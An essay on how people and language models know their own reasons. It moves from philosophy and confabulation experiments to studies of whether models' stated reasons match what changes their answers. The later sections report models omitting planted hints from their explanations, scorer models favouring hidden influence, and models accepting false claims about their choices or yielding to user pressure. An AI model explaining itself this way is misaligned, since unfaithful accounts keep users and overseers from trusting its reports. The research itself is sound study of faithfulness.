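Self-interpretation theories hold that people usually learn their attitudes and reasons from evidence about themselves. For example, Clara might read a newspaper article hours before she comes to believe that the president is in town. If she remembers that the article left her unconvinced, she has evidence that it isn't why she believes this now. A friend who had spent the day with her could draw the same conclusion. The theories differ over how much evidence a person has that an observer lacks. Their defenders cite experiments in which people explained their own choices fluently but wrongly.

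### Evidence that only the thinker has

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle (*The Concept of Mind*, 1949) thought that knowledge of oneself differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, and that any difference arises because we are always present to observe our own behaviour. Ines, for example, has attended all her own meetings with applicants, while her colleague Tom has attended only a few. She also hears what she says to herself. Ryle described this as eavesdropping on a silent monologue and saw nothing special in it, since she could listen to Tom in the same way if he spoke aloud. But Tom can't overhear her silent remarks, so she has some evidence that he lacks.

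Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, relies much more on this private evidence. In her main example, a young woman named Katherine is standing by her sleeping son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She doesn't know whether they express a wish for another child or only raise the question. She then notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn while putting away clothes her son has outgrown, and that she feels something like envy when an acquaintance reveals a pregnancy. She tries saying "I want another child" to herself to see whether she feels settled or resists. She can also imagine a baby in her arms and notice whether this makes her happy.

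Lawlor calls these words, images and feelings "internal promptings". Katherine infers what probably caused them, and if the best explanation is that she wants another child, she has discovered what she wants. The discovery takes effort and can go wrong. It also differs from deciding what to want, since Katherine could be sure there are excellent reasons to have another child and still wonder whether she wants one. Lawlor allows that people may know simple wants, such as wanting a cool drink, without any search.

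Quassim Cassam goes further in *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. He argues that inference is the main source of our knowledge of our standing attitudes, which persist while we sleep. We could know these attitudes by inference, by inward observation or on no basis at all, and he rejects the last two. He argues that knowledge with no basis would have to be trivial, like knowing that I am here now, but people make mistakes about their own attitudes and some know themselves better than others do. Cassam says that an argument by elimination like this is only as strong as its case against the alternatives.

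Cassam's evidence includes judgements, dreams, inner speech and passing feelings as well as behaviour. Someone who orders champagne may realise, when she hears herself say it, that she wanted a vodka martini. The inference can also be fast and unconscious, so his theory allows for people who seem to "just know" what they want. This makes the theory harder to refute but also harder to support, because the experience of knowing without inference is no longer evidence for or against it. Cassam also treats the transparency method as a kind of inference. On his account, Ines judges that she ought to believe that the applicant will default, assumes that she believes what she ought to believe, and concludes that she does believe it. Byrne's schema is an inference too, but it doesn't need this assumption about Ines.

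The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Carruthers's hypothesis that a single "mindreading" system works out both what other people think and what we think ourselves. On his account, the system evolved for social purposes, and people only later came to use it on themselves. Its input is sensory, and it interprets this input using background information and facts about the situation. For Ines, the input includes her inner speech, which Tom can't hear. But the system has no direct access to her belief that the applicant will default, so she has to infer it from its effects, as Tom would, though she can observe more of them.

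On these theories, people have causal access to their own minds, but only indirectly. If Ines's belief causes her to mutter "he'll never pay this back", and she relies on that remark when she reports what she believes, then a different belief would have led to a different report. Moran objects that someone who has to interpret herself to learn what she believes is alienated from her own beliefs. Proponents also have to explain how people become aware of the evidence they interpret, since Katherine can't infer anything from a feeling of envy unless she is aware of the feeling. Carruthers answers that people can recognise some states from raw sensory data alone, without interpretation.

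Reasons are harder to infer than attitudes. Suppose Ines wonders whether she turned an applicant down because of his income or because she disliked him. She might recall a sinking feeling when he walked in, remember approving someone with the same income last week, or imagine the same file with a different name on it. Tom could check the earlier approval but not the feeling. None of this shows which reason was hers, because a thought or feeling can accompany a decision without influencing it. According to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people are remarkably bad at telling which of their thoughts and feelings influenced a decision.

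### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

The identical products in the experiment mentioned earlier were four pairs of nylon stockings. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that 52 passers-by in a shop examined them and said which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked why, they cited things like the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers hadn't planned to study position and had been trying, without success, to influence people's choices with smells.

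In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected "ocean" and "moon" to bring Tide to mind. Across eight such sets of cues, memorising the pairs raised the proportion of students who gave the expected word from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and said instead, for instance, that their mother used Tide. Some of them were probably right. If 10 per cent would have given the expected word without any cue, then about half of the students who gave it after memorising the pairs would have done so anyway.

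People also believed in influences that weren't there. Researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing it made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have done so. Someone who tries to discover her reasons by imagining a different case may make the same mistake. When Ines pictures the file under another name, her imagined reaction may only reflect her opinion about what makes a difference.

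Nisbett and Wilson think people make such mistakes because, when asked about their responses, they judge what would plausibly cause a response of that kind instead of consulting a memory of how it came about. If someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies hadn't been there. Someone who wasn't at the party could have given the same explanation.

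Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee during her interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how each factor had affected each judgement. Observers who hadn't seen the file guessed how such factors would affect their own judgements. The researchers then compared the average reports, the average guesses and the factors' actual effects. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

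| Judgement | Agreement between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Agreement between readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other judgements, both groups were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the two groups were applying the same theories, which happened to be correct for intelligence because the culture is clear about what indicates it. Under the strict test they propose, a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer with a general description of the situation.

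They apply similar reasoning to experts. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say, with at least some accuracy, which factors they rely on, but they may just be remembering the rules they learned in training. Likewise, if Ines's bank taught her to refuse people with low incomes, her explanation that "his income was too low" will usually be correct, but Tom could have given it without opening the file.

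The comparison with observers is less decisive than the figures suggest, because each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee endeared the applicant to one reader and annoyed another, and both said so, their accurate reports would cancel out along with the effects. Critics who reanalysed the data reported clear evidence that the readers did have some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. They add that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position for fear of looking foolish, and that a factor that made a difference need not have been the most important one, so people who cited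 something else may often have been right to do so.

### Explanations of choices that nobody made

In the stocking experiment, more people chose the pair on the right than chance would predict, but no one can say which of them would have chosen it anyway, so the evidence is only about the group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect errors in individual people's explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

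On 354 such trials, people noticed the switch at once only 46 times, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. People were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked less alike. Those who hadn't noticed then explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Judges who didn't know which explanations followed a switch rated those that did as no less confident, detailed or emotional than the others. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was widely cited but no longer being continued.

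Some people said they had chosen a woman for a feature that only the wrong photograph showed, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. That feature can't have been the reason for their original choice. Others, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled, when it was the woman they had originally picked who was smiling. Their original choice was still shaping their explanation. Many explanations were too general to assign to either face.

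Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal, and that even the explanations people gave when nothing had been switched are suspect. The similarity of the explanations shows that a listener can't tell true ones from false ones by how they sound. It doesn't show that confabulation is normal, because someone who correctly remembers choosing a face for its smile may sound exactly like someone who cites dark hair they have only just noticed. The trick also gives people a false belief about what they chose, which they then try to make sense of, and people making ordinary choices rarely have such a belief.

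The effect extends beyond faces. In a later experiment with tastes and smells, people detected no more than half of the switches, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Keeling describes a 2012 study in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed moral statements that people had just rated. Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of two reversed positions. Participants who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent then explained why innocent people should never be hurt. Researchers have since run a version of the test on language models.

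Some dramatic confabulations come from people who had the main connection between the halves of their brain cut to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one such patient, a teenager they called P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a picture of a snowy scene to the right half. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The first explanation was correct, but he made up the second, and he gave no sign that he was guessing.

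The half of the brain that was speaking had seen the shovel but not the snow, so it had no information about why the left hand had picked the shovel. This shows that people can explain themselves fluently without access to the cause of what they did. People with intact brains may still have that access, because they have the connection that the surgery cut.

### What the findings leave open

Wilson later gave up part of the 1977 argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2002 statement that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses to the extent that "the conscious self" caused them. If Ines consciously reasoned from the low income to a refusal, and this reasoning made her refuse, she is in a better position than Tom to know why.

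That concession covers much ordinary reasoning, but it doesn't explain how people know that their conscious reasoning led to their conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson had already discussed a case in which this was doubtful. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they got stuck, he casually set one of the cords moving. Most of them soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One subject, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have pictured them, and the picture may even have helped, but he couldn't tell from having it what had prompted the solution. Ines could likewise remember thinking about the income and be wrong that the thought persuaded her.

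Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and that this can make them more accurate than an observer. For example, Ines may know that she never looked at the applicant's name. Nisbett and Wilson describe this as access to the contents of the mind, not to its processes. But a motivating reason is a consideration that the person had in mind, so their concession covers more of what people need to know about their own reasons than it seems to.

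*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that we should expect introspection to reveal only the process. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and chose the one that seemed sheerest, without knowing what made it seem so. Keeling mentions a similar defence of the shoppers. If the pair on the right looked sheerer to them, then sheerness was their reason, and they were ignorant only of what made the pair look that way. Nisbett and Wilson suggest instead that shoppers habitually look around before committing themselves and so favour what they see last, in which case sheerness had no effect on the choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody measured how the stockings looked to people before they chose.

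Cox (2018), in *Knowing why*, argues that Nisbett and Wilson overlooked an alternative explanation of their findings, and that people can know why they act or think as they do without inferring it. The transparency method suggests how such an explanation might account for the agreement between subjects and observers. If a shopper answers "why?" by considering what is good about the stockings, she will mention their sheerness, and so will an observer who considers the same stockings. They agree because they are thinking about the same product, and neither needs a theory about what causes people to like things.

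This interpretation would also explain the exception in the job-applicant study. Superb academic credentials are a good reason to think someone intelligent, and the readers' judgements of intelligence presumably responded to good reasons. Expecting to meet someone isn't a good reason for liking her, but earlier research had found that it makes people more favourable. Readers who looked for good reasons would therefore identify the influence of the credentials but miss the influence of expecting to meet her.

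Other results don't fit so well. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their opinion of the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. A noise outside isn't a reason to find a film less interesting, so they must have relied on an idea of what affects people. However, the experimenters had asked whether the noise influenced them, not why they rated the film as they did. People may look for good reasons when asked why, and rely on a theory when asked about a particular influence. The job-applicant study also asked about particular influences. So the best evidence that people use the same theories as observers comes from studies that asked a different question from the one Ines's colleague asked her.

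### What confabulators are doing

Self-interpretation theorists think the shopper who praises the sheerness of her stockings has made an ordinary mistake about a cause. She assumes that people choose stockings for their sheerness and wrongly infers that she did too, a mistake she could also make about someone else.

Keeling objects that people don't make the same mistakes about themselves as about others. They are more inclined to credit themselves with reasons. She cites a study in which people described a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent. They gave more reasons and fewer background causes for what they had done than a stranger did when explaining the same behaviour. In another study, researchers told one member of each pair that they had done well on a test and the other that they had done badly. Those told they had done well thought better of the test. When participants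 then heard about this self-serving tendency, they recognised it more readily in the other person's opinion than in their own.

A self-interpretation theorist could reply that people have more evidence about themselves, and that some of it is misleading. Keeling points to a follow-up study in which participants received a report of what their partner had been thinking, but the report hardly changed their verdicts. Also, a shopper's private evidence should often make her doubt that she had a reason at all, since the stockings look the same to her and she may not remember comparing them. Keeling's case is still incomplete, because the study of conflicts concerned actions rather than attitudes, and she acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people confabulate reasons more readily for their own attitudes than for other people's.

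Keeling's own account is that the shopper confabulates because she wants to have met her obligation to know her reasons. Keeling suggests that this wish distorts the shopper's view of the evidence by making favourable evidence vivid and easy to recall, as in the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of self-deception. The shopper gives weight to the fact that sheerness would be a good reason and overlooks that she can't remember noticing it. People in experiments by Wilson and colleagues made up reasons even after being told that nobody would read what they wrote, which counts against the simpler explanation that people are embarrassed to say "I don't know".

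Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini thinks both accounts focus too much on psychology. On her view, confabulators are mainly arguing that their choice or belief is justified, and the reasons they give are their premises. She relies on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved to persuade others, not to find the truth. This would explain why confabulated reasons are often poor, why people rarely check them, and why people confabulate less about others, whose choices they have no need to defend. The participants who wrote for no reader may have been preparing for later challenges.

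Her best evidence comes from Jonathan Haidt's research on moral judgement. Haidt told people a story about a brother and sister who make love, which ruled out pregnancy and emotional harm. Most people immediately said it was wrong and then looked for reasons. They mentioned inbreeding, remembered that the couple had used contraception, and moved on to something else. They behaved like people defending a position. If they had been describing what originally led them to their verdict, they would have had no cause to change their answer when a reason turned out to be bad, because a bad reason can still be the one that moved someone.

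Bergamaschi Ganapini also discusses a man with a damaged memory who said that he had been married for about four months. When someone pointed out that he had four grown-up children, he replied that they were adopted. His reply was meant to defend his belief that he was newly married, not to explain how he had come to hold it.

These cases show that some confabulations are defences, but in both cases a defence was roughly the appropriate response. The man was answering an objection, and "Why do you think it's wrong?" usually invites a justification. People who hear the question that way don't misdescribe their own minds by giving one. A request to explain why they chose a photograph is more clearly about the choice, and "I chose her because she had dark hair" is a claim about the past, even if the speaker also means it as a defence. The three accounts can also overlap. Keeling allows that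 the wish to have met an obligation might work by distorting an inference, and Bergamaschi Ganapini accepts that people sometimes offer their justifications as explanations too.

### When a false explanation counts against the transparency method

If the self-interpretation theorists are right and the shopper applied a theory about what people like, she wasn't using the transparency method, and her mistake isn't evidence about how reliable that method is. The problem for the method would instead be that people don't use it, at least in situations like hers.

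If she was defending her choice, her false explanation matters even less, because she was arguing for the stockings, not trying to find out why she chose them. But if true explanations come from the same habit of self-defence, they aren't evidence that people know their reasons. Ines might cite the low income because it would satisfy a critic, and her explanation might be true only because the low income also happened to persuade her.

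Keeling draws a more optimistic conclusion. People everywhere seem to feel obliged to know their reasons. She thinks it simplest to suppose that they really are obliged to, and she counts this in favour of agentialism. That step is doubtful, because people can share an expectation that they are unable to meet. She accepts that our knowledge of our own reasons may be no more reliable than our knowledge of other people's, but she thinks it is special because we reach it in a different way and are answerable for having it.

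Her account of how people confabulate nonetheless strengthens Kinakin's objection to her account of how they know their reasons. The shopper who cites sheerness and Ines, who cites the low income, reach their explanations in the same way, but only Ines is right, because only she was influenced by the good reason she cites. A false explanation like the shopper's therefore counts against the idea that using the method is enough for knowledge, though the method might still be right nearly all the time.

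How often a search for good reasons finds the real ones depends on how often people's choices resemble the choice between the stockings. We can't learn this from the experiments, because the researchers set out to find or create cases where explanations would fail. The experiments do suggest that the search is less reliable when the options are nearly equal, because something other than a difference in their merits has to decide, and the search will still come up with a reason. It should usually find what moved people when the considerations clearly favour one option and people have learned to respond to them. So Ines is more likely to be right about why she turned down a man with no income than about why, of two almost identical applicants, she approved the one she saw last.

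## Tests that compare a model's stated reasons with what changes its answers

Researchers can give a language model the same question again with one detail changed, such as an applicant's name, and no memory of its first answer. They can't do the same with a shopper choosing stockings, because they can't erase her memory of her first choice. Researchers have used such tests to compare the reasons models give with what changes their answers. The results look contradictory. Models often leave out a feature that changed their answer, yet observers who read a model's explanations predict its behaviour better than observers who don't.

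### Adding a cue and reading the explanation

In the standard test, a researcher asks a question with and without an added cue, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If $M$ stands for the model's answer, a case counts only when

$$M(\text{question}) = A \quad \text{and} \quad M(\text{question} + \text{cue for } B) = B.$$

The researcher then checks whether the explanation given with answer B mentions the cue, and reports the share of counted cases in which it does. The researcher excludes cases where the answer stayed the same, because the cue may have had no effect.

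The score depends on which answer changes researchers count and how they judge the explanations. Models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found such changes in 1 to 5 per cent of cases, against 10 to 30 per cent for most of their cues, so some of the switches they counted were probably noise. They gave credit only when an explanation described the cue's effect on the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues, in their study of loans and hiring, gave credit even when a model mentioned a feature only to dismiss it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a study than between studies.

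Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking a model for an explanation can change its decision, and that a single run is weak evidence when the model's output is partly random.

### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They gave models hard reasoning problems and planted misleading features in the prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. These features changed the answers of models such as GPT-3.5. The chains of thought contained reasons for the new answers but did not mention the planted features.

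Since then, companies have built reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. Chua and Evans tested three of them on general-knowledge questions, along with seven ordinary models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Llama 3.3 70B, and the ordinary counterparts of the three reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of switched answers in which the model described the hint's effect.

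| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the option | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A long argument supports the option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A black square marks the option, as it marked the right answers in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| The option already stands in the model's own turn as its answer | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
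| The user doubts the model's first answer and asks "Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

The reasoning models mentioned most hints much more often, though they still usually left them out. For the hint in the fourth row, the researchers used a prefill, placing an answer in the model's own turn as if the model had written it, and then asked the model to reconsider. Models that kept the planted answer almost never said that it had influenced them. Chua and Evans suspect that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others, so that a model will cite a professor but won't say that it changed its answer because a user doubted it.

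Chua and Evans also examined why ordinary models do so badly. Developers often train such models with a second model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans didn't have access to companies' scoring models, so they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that hid the hint's influence in 63 to 71 per cent of pairs. A model trained on such ratings would learn not to mention hints. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not significantly help.

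Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including answers hidden in the question's metadata and answers the model was apparently not supposed to see. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted a hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, it still acknowledged them less than 2 per cent of the time.

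Young gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve open-weight models. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did, so low rates are not inevitable in language models.

Most of these models write their reasoning in a separate block before the answer that the user reads. Young searched the reasoning and the answers for words that acknowledge the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning blocks but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A keyword count can't establish this, since an answer is usually shorter than the reasoning and may leave out most of it. But the gap still matters to a clerk who sees only the answer, because the model may have acknowledged the hint in its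 reasoning and then left it out of its explanation.

Hints about professors and black squares are artificial. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had a language model read a sample of applications and suggest which features to test. In the hiring task, Claude Sonnet 4 selected women up to 5.1 percentage points more often than men, and QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points. The models usually did not cite these features. Still, their reasoning was often informative. Of the model-feature combinations for which the researchers reported no hidden bias, they had set aside 83 per cent because the model did cite the feature.

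### What would have changed the answer

The clerk could also ask what would have led the model to approve the loan. If the model answers, "I would have approved it if the income had been £40,000," the clerk can check this claim about its behaviour by submitting the same application with that income in a new conversation.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested claims of this kind on simple prediction tasks. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask about all of them and map exactly where the model's answer changed. The other tasks, on house prices and heart disease, used four features each. For every case, the researchers then asked the model to change the description so that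 it would have given the opposite answer.

They judged each proposal in two ways. A proposal was valid if it did change the model's answer in a new conversation. To see whether it was also minimal, they calculated its excess distance,

$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*),$$

where $z$ is the original case, $z'$ the model's proposal, $z^*$ the nearest case that would have changed the answer, and $d$ a distance that runs from 0 to 1 across the whole range of cases.

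Without further instructions, the models proposed changes that were nearly always valid but far larger than necessary. The changes OpenAI's o3 proposed were always valid, but they overshot by an average of 16 per cent of the range for incomes, 42 per cent for houses and 50 per cent for heart disease. When asked what would have made a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46 per cent of cases.

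When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly proposed changes too small to work. On the income task, the average share of valid proposals fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all tasks, the models found the nearest effective change 14.9 per cent of the time, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task. More capable models did not do clearly better. Besides o3, the researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

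Unstable answers don't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of its failed proposals failed under every wording. Arithmetic isn't the main problem either, since the reasoning models picked the nearest of four cases 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers also read 30 of the chains of thought that one of the DeepSeek models produced about houses. None included an attempt to predict the model's own answer. They described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model that couldn't be consulted. Telling the model to predict its own answer step by step raised the share of valid proposals only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

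Someone who used the transparency method on the wrong question would fail in roughly this way. Thinking about houses is a good way to learn that more bedrooms make a house more expensive, and a model that has learned this will usually choose the right direction. But the exact size at which its answer changes is a fact about the model, so thinking about houses won't reveal it.

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), seems more favourable. It tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another. The models then had to edit each text just enough to reverse their own classification. Larger models succeeded much more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of 12 percentage points.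 But the models in the 2025 study could already reverse their answers when they didn't have to make the smallest possible change. A model can do this by knowing about reviews, without knowing anything about itself, because replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review would change almost any reader's verdict.

A comparison by Kalyvas and colleagues supports this reading. When they had the models first identify the words behind their classification, the explanations became more plausible and less faithful, because the edits more closely matched the evidence that human annotators had marked but reversed the models' own answers less often.

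Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether a model that says it rejected an option because a fact was missing changes its answer when given that fact. Llama 3.1 8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It rejected one option, saying that the description did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence that did, the model switched to that option. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length had no effect. In this case, the stated reason seems to have affected the model's answer.

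The pattern was much weaker over many cases. With four options, three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) were more likely to switch after the missing fact than after the irrelevant sentence, with an odds ratio of 3.57 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.54 to 8.26. Rastogi found no clear difference for the same comparison with six options, or for three other small models. In the study's strongest effect, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when attached to the option the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned, which was unrelated to the stated reason. In preliminary trials, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the description already included the fact that the model called missing.

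### Explanations that help an outsider predict

Tests with planted hints work only while hints still influence models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hints influence models less often as models improve, so the tests will run out of cases. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps someone else predict the model's behavior.

Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer sees the patient's details and the decision, and has to predict what the model will decide about a similar patient. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with explanations, the measure is

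$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

which stands for "normalized simulatability gain". If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, they have corrected a third of the errors, and the score is one third.

The researchers took 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair usually differed in at most two features. Five language models served as the observers. Explanations from all 18 models tested, which came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, helped the observers. The scores ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer twice. A perfect observer would have scored only 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, whose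 actual score was 35.6.

Some explanations misled the observers who read them. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers make the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model, and in 5.8 to 8.8 per cent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models for which they list results. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The principle is reasonable, but it can't have determined the models' choices, because it applied equally to both versions.

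Explanations were least useful for such moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6 per cent, and most useful for predictions about diabetes, with 42.8 per cent. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Models therefore also misdescribe the influence of legitimate reasons, presumably because it is hard to say how much weight each one carries.

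Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked almost as well. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes, and the difference in the other families was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The researchers take this difference as evidence of privileged access. Even if they are right, most of the benefit comes from content that another model could have written without access to how the answer was produced.

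### Explaining a choice that the model did not make

In experiments on choice blindness, people defended photographs they had rejected as if they had chosen them. These experiments suggest a more direct test of where a model's explanations come from, which is to tell the model that it chose the other option and see whether it explains that choice instead.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first showed that people do this with text. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot replies, and 200 times Wu showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed 9 per cent of these swaps. Wu then had fifteen models make the same kind of comparison and give their reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told each model that it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had called one reply unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu said it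 had preferred that reply, DeepSeek-V3 praised the reply as focused, clear and relevant.

That was unusual. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Command-A, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, two Mistral models, three Llama models and three Qwen models. The models had an advantage over the people because the conversation still contained what the models had written, so anyone else who read it could also have corrected the mistake.

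Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had stated only their choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 now accepted the false attribution in 51.7 per cent of cases, up from 1.5. Three other models also did significantly worse, while six remained nearly perfect. The label with the original choice was still in the conversation, so the models that failed missed evidence available to an outsider. They seem to have accepted the experimenter's claim about what they had chosen and then given a task-grounded explanation, by looking for considerations in favour of that choice. The models that passed may just have read the label, so their success isn't evidence that they remembered choosing.

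Most models switched much more often when Wu correctly told them which reply they had chosen but said that the other was much better. The median model switched in 91.4 per cent of these cases. These models were giving way to pressure rather than being mistaken about what they had chosen.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) reversed the usual design by changing something that should make no difference. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. At each step they rated their own strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning them to a neutral state, although it did nothing for the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool that only reported the system's status had a smaller effect in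 every model.

These ratings report states rather than reasons, but they raise the same problem. Szeider points out that the models may simply have given ratings that fit the story the tool's description suggested. Or the description may have changed something in the models that they then reported correctly, as a sugar pill can really reduce pain. Under the second interpretation, the models had causal access to the state they reported. Under either interpretation, a user can't tell from a low rating whether the task is going well.

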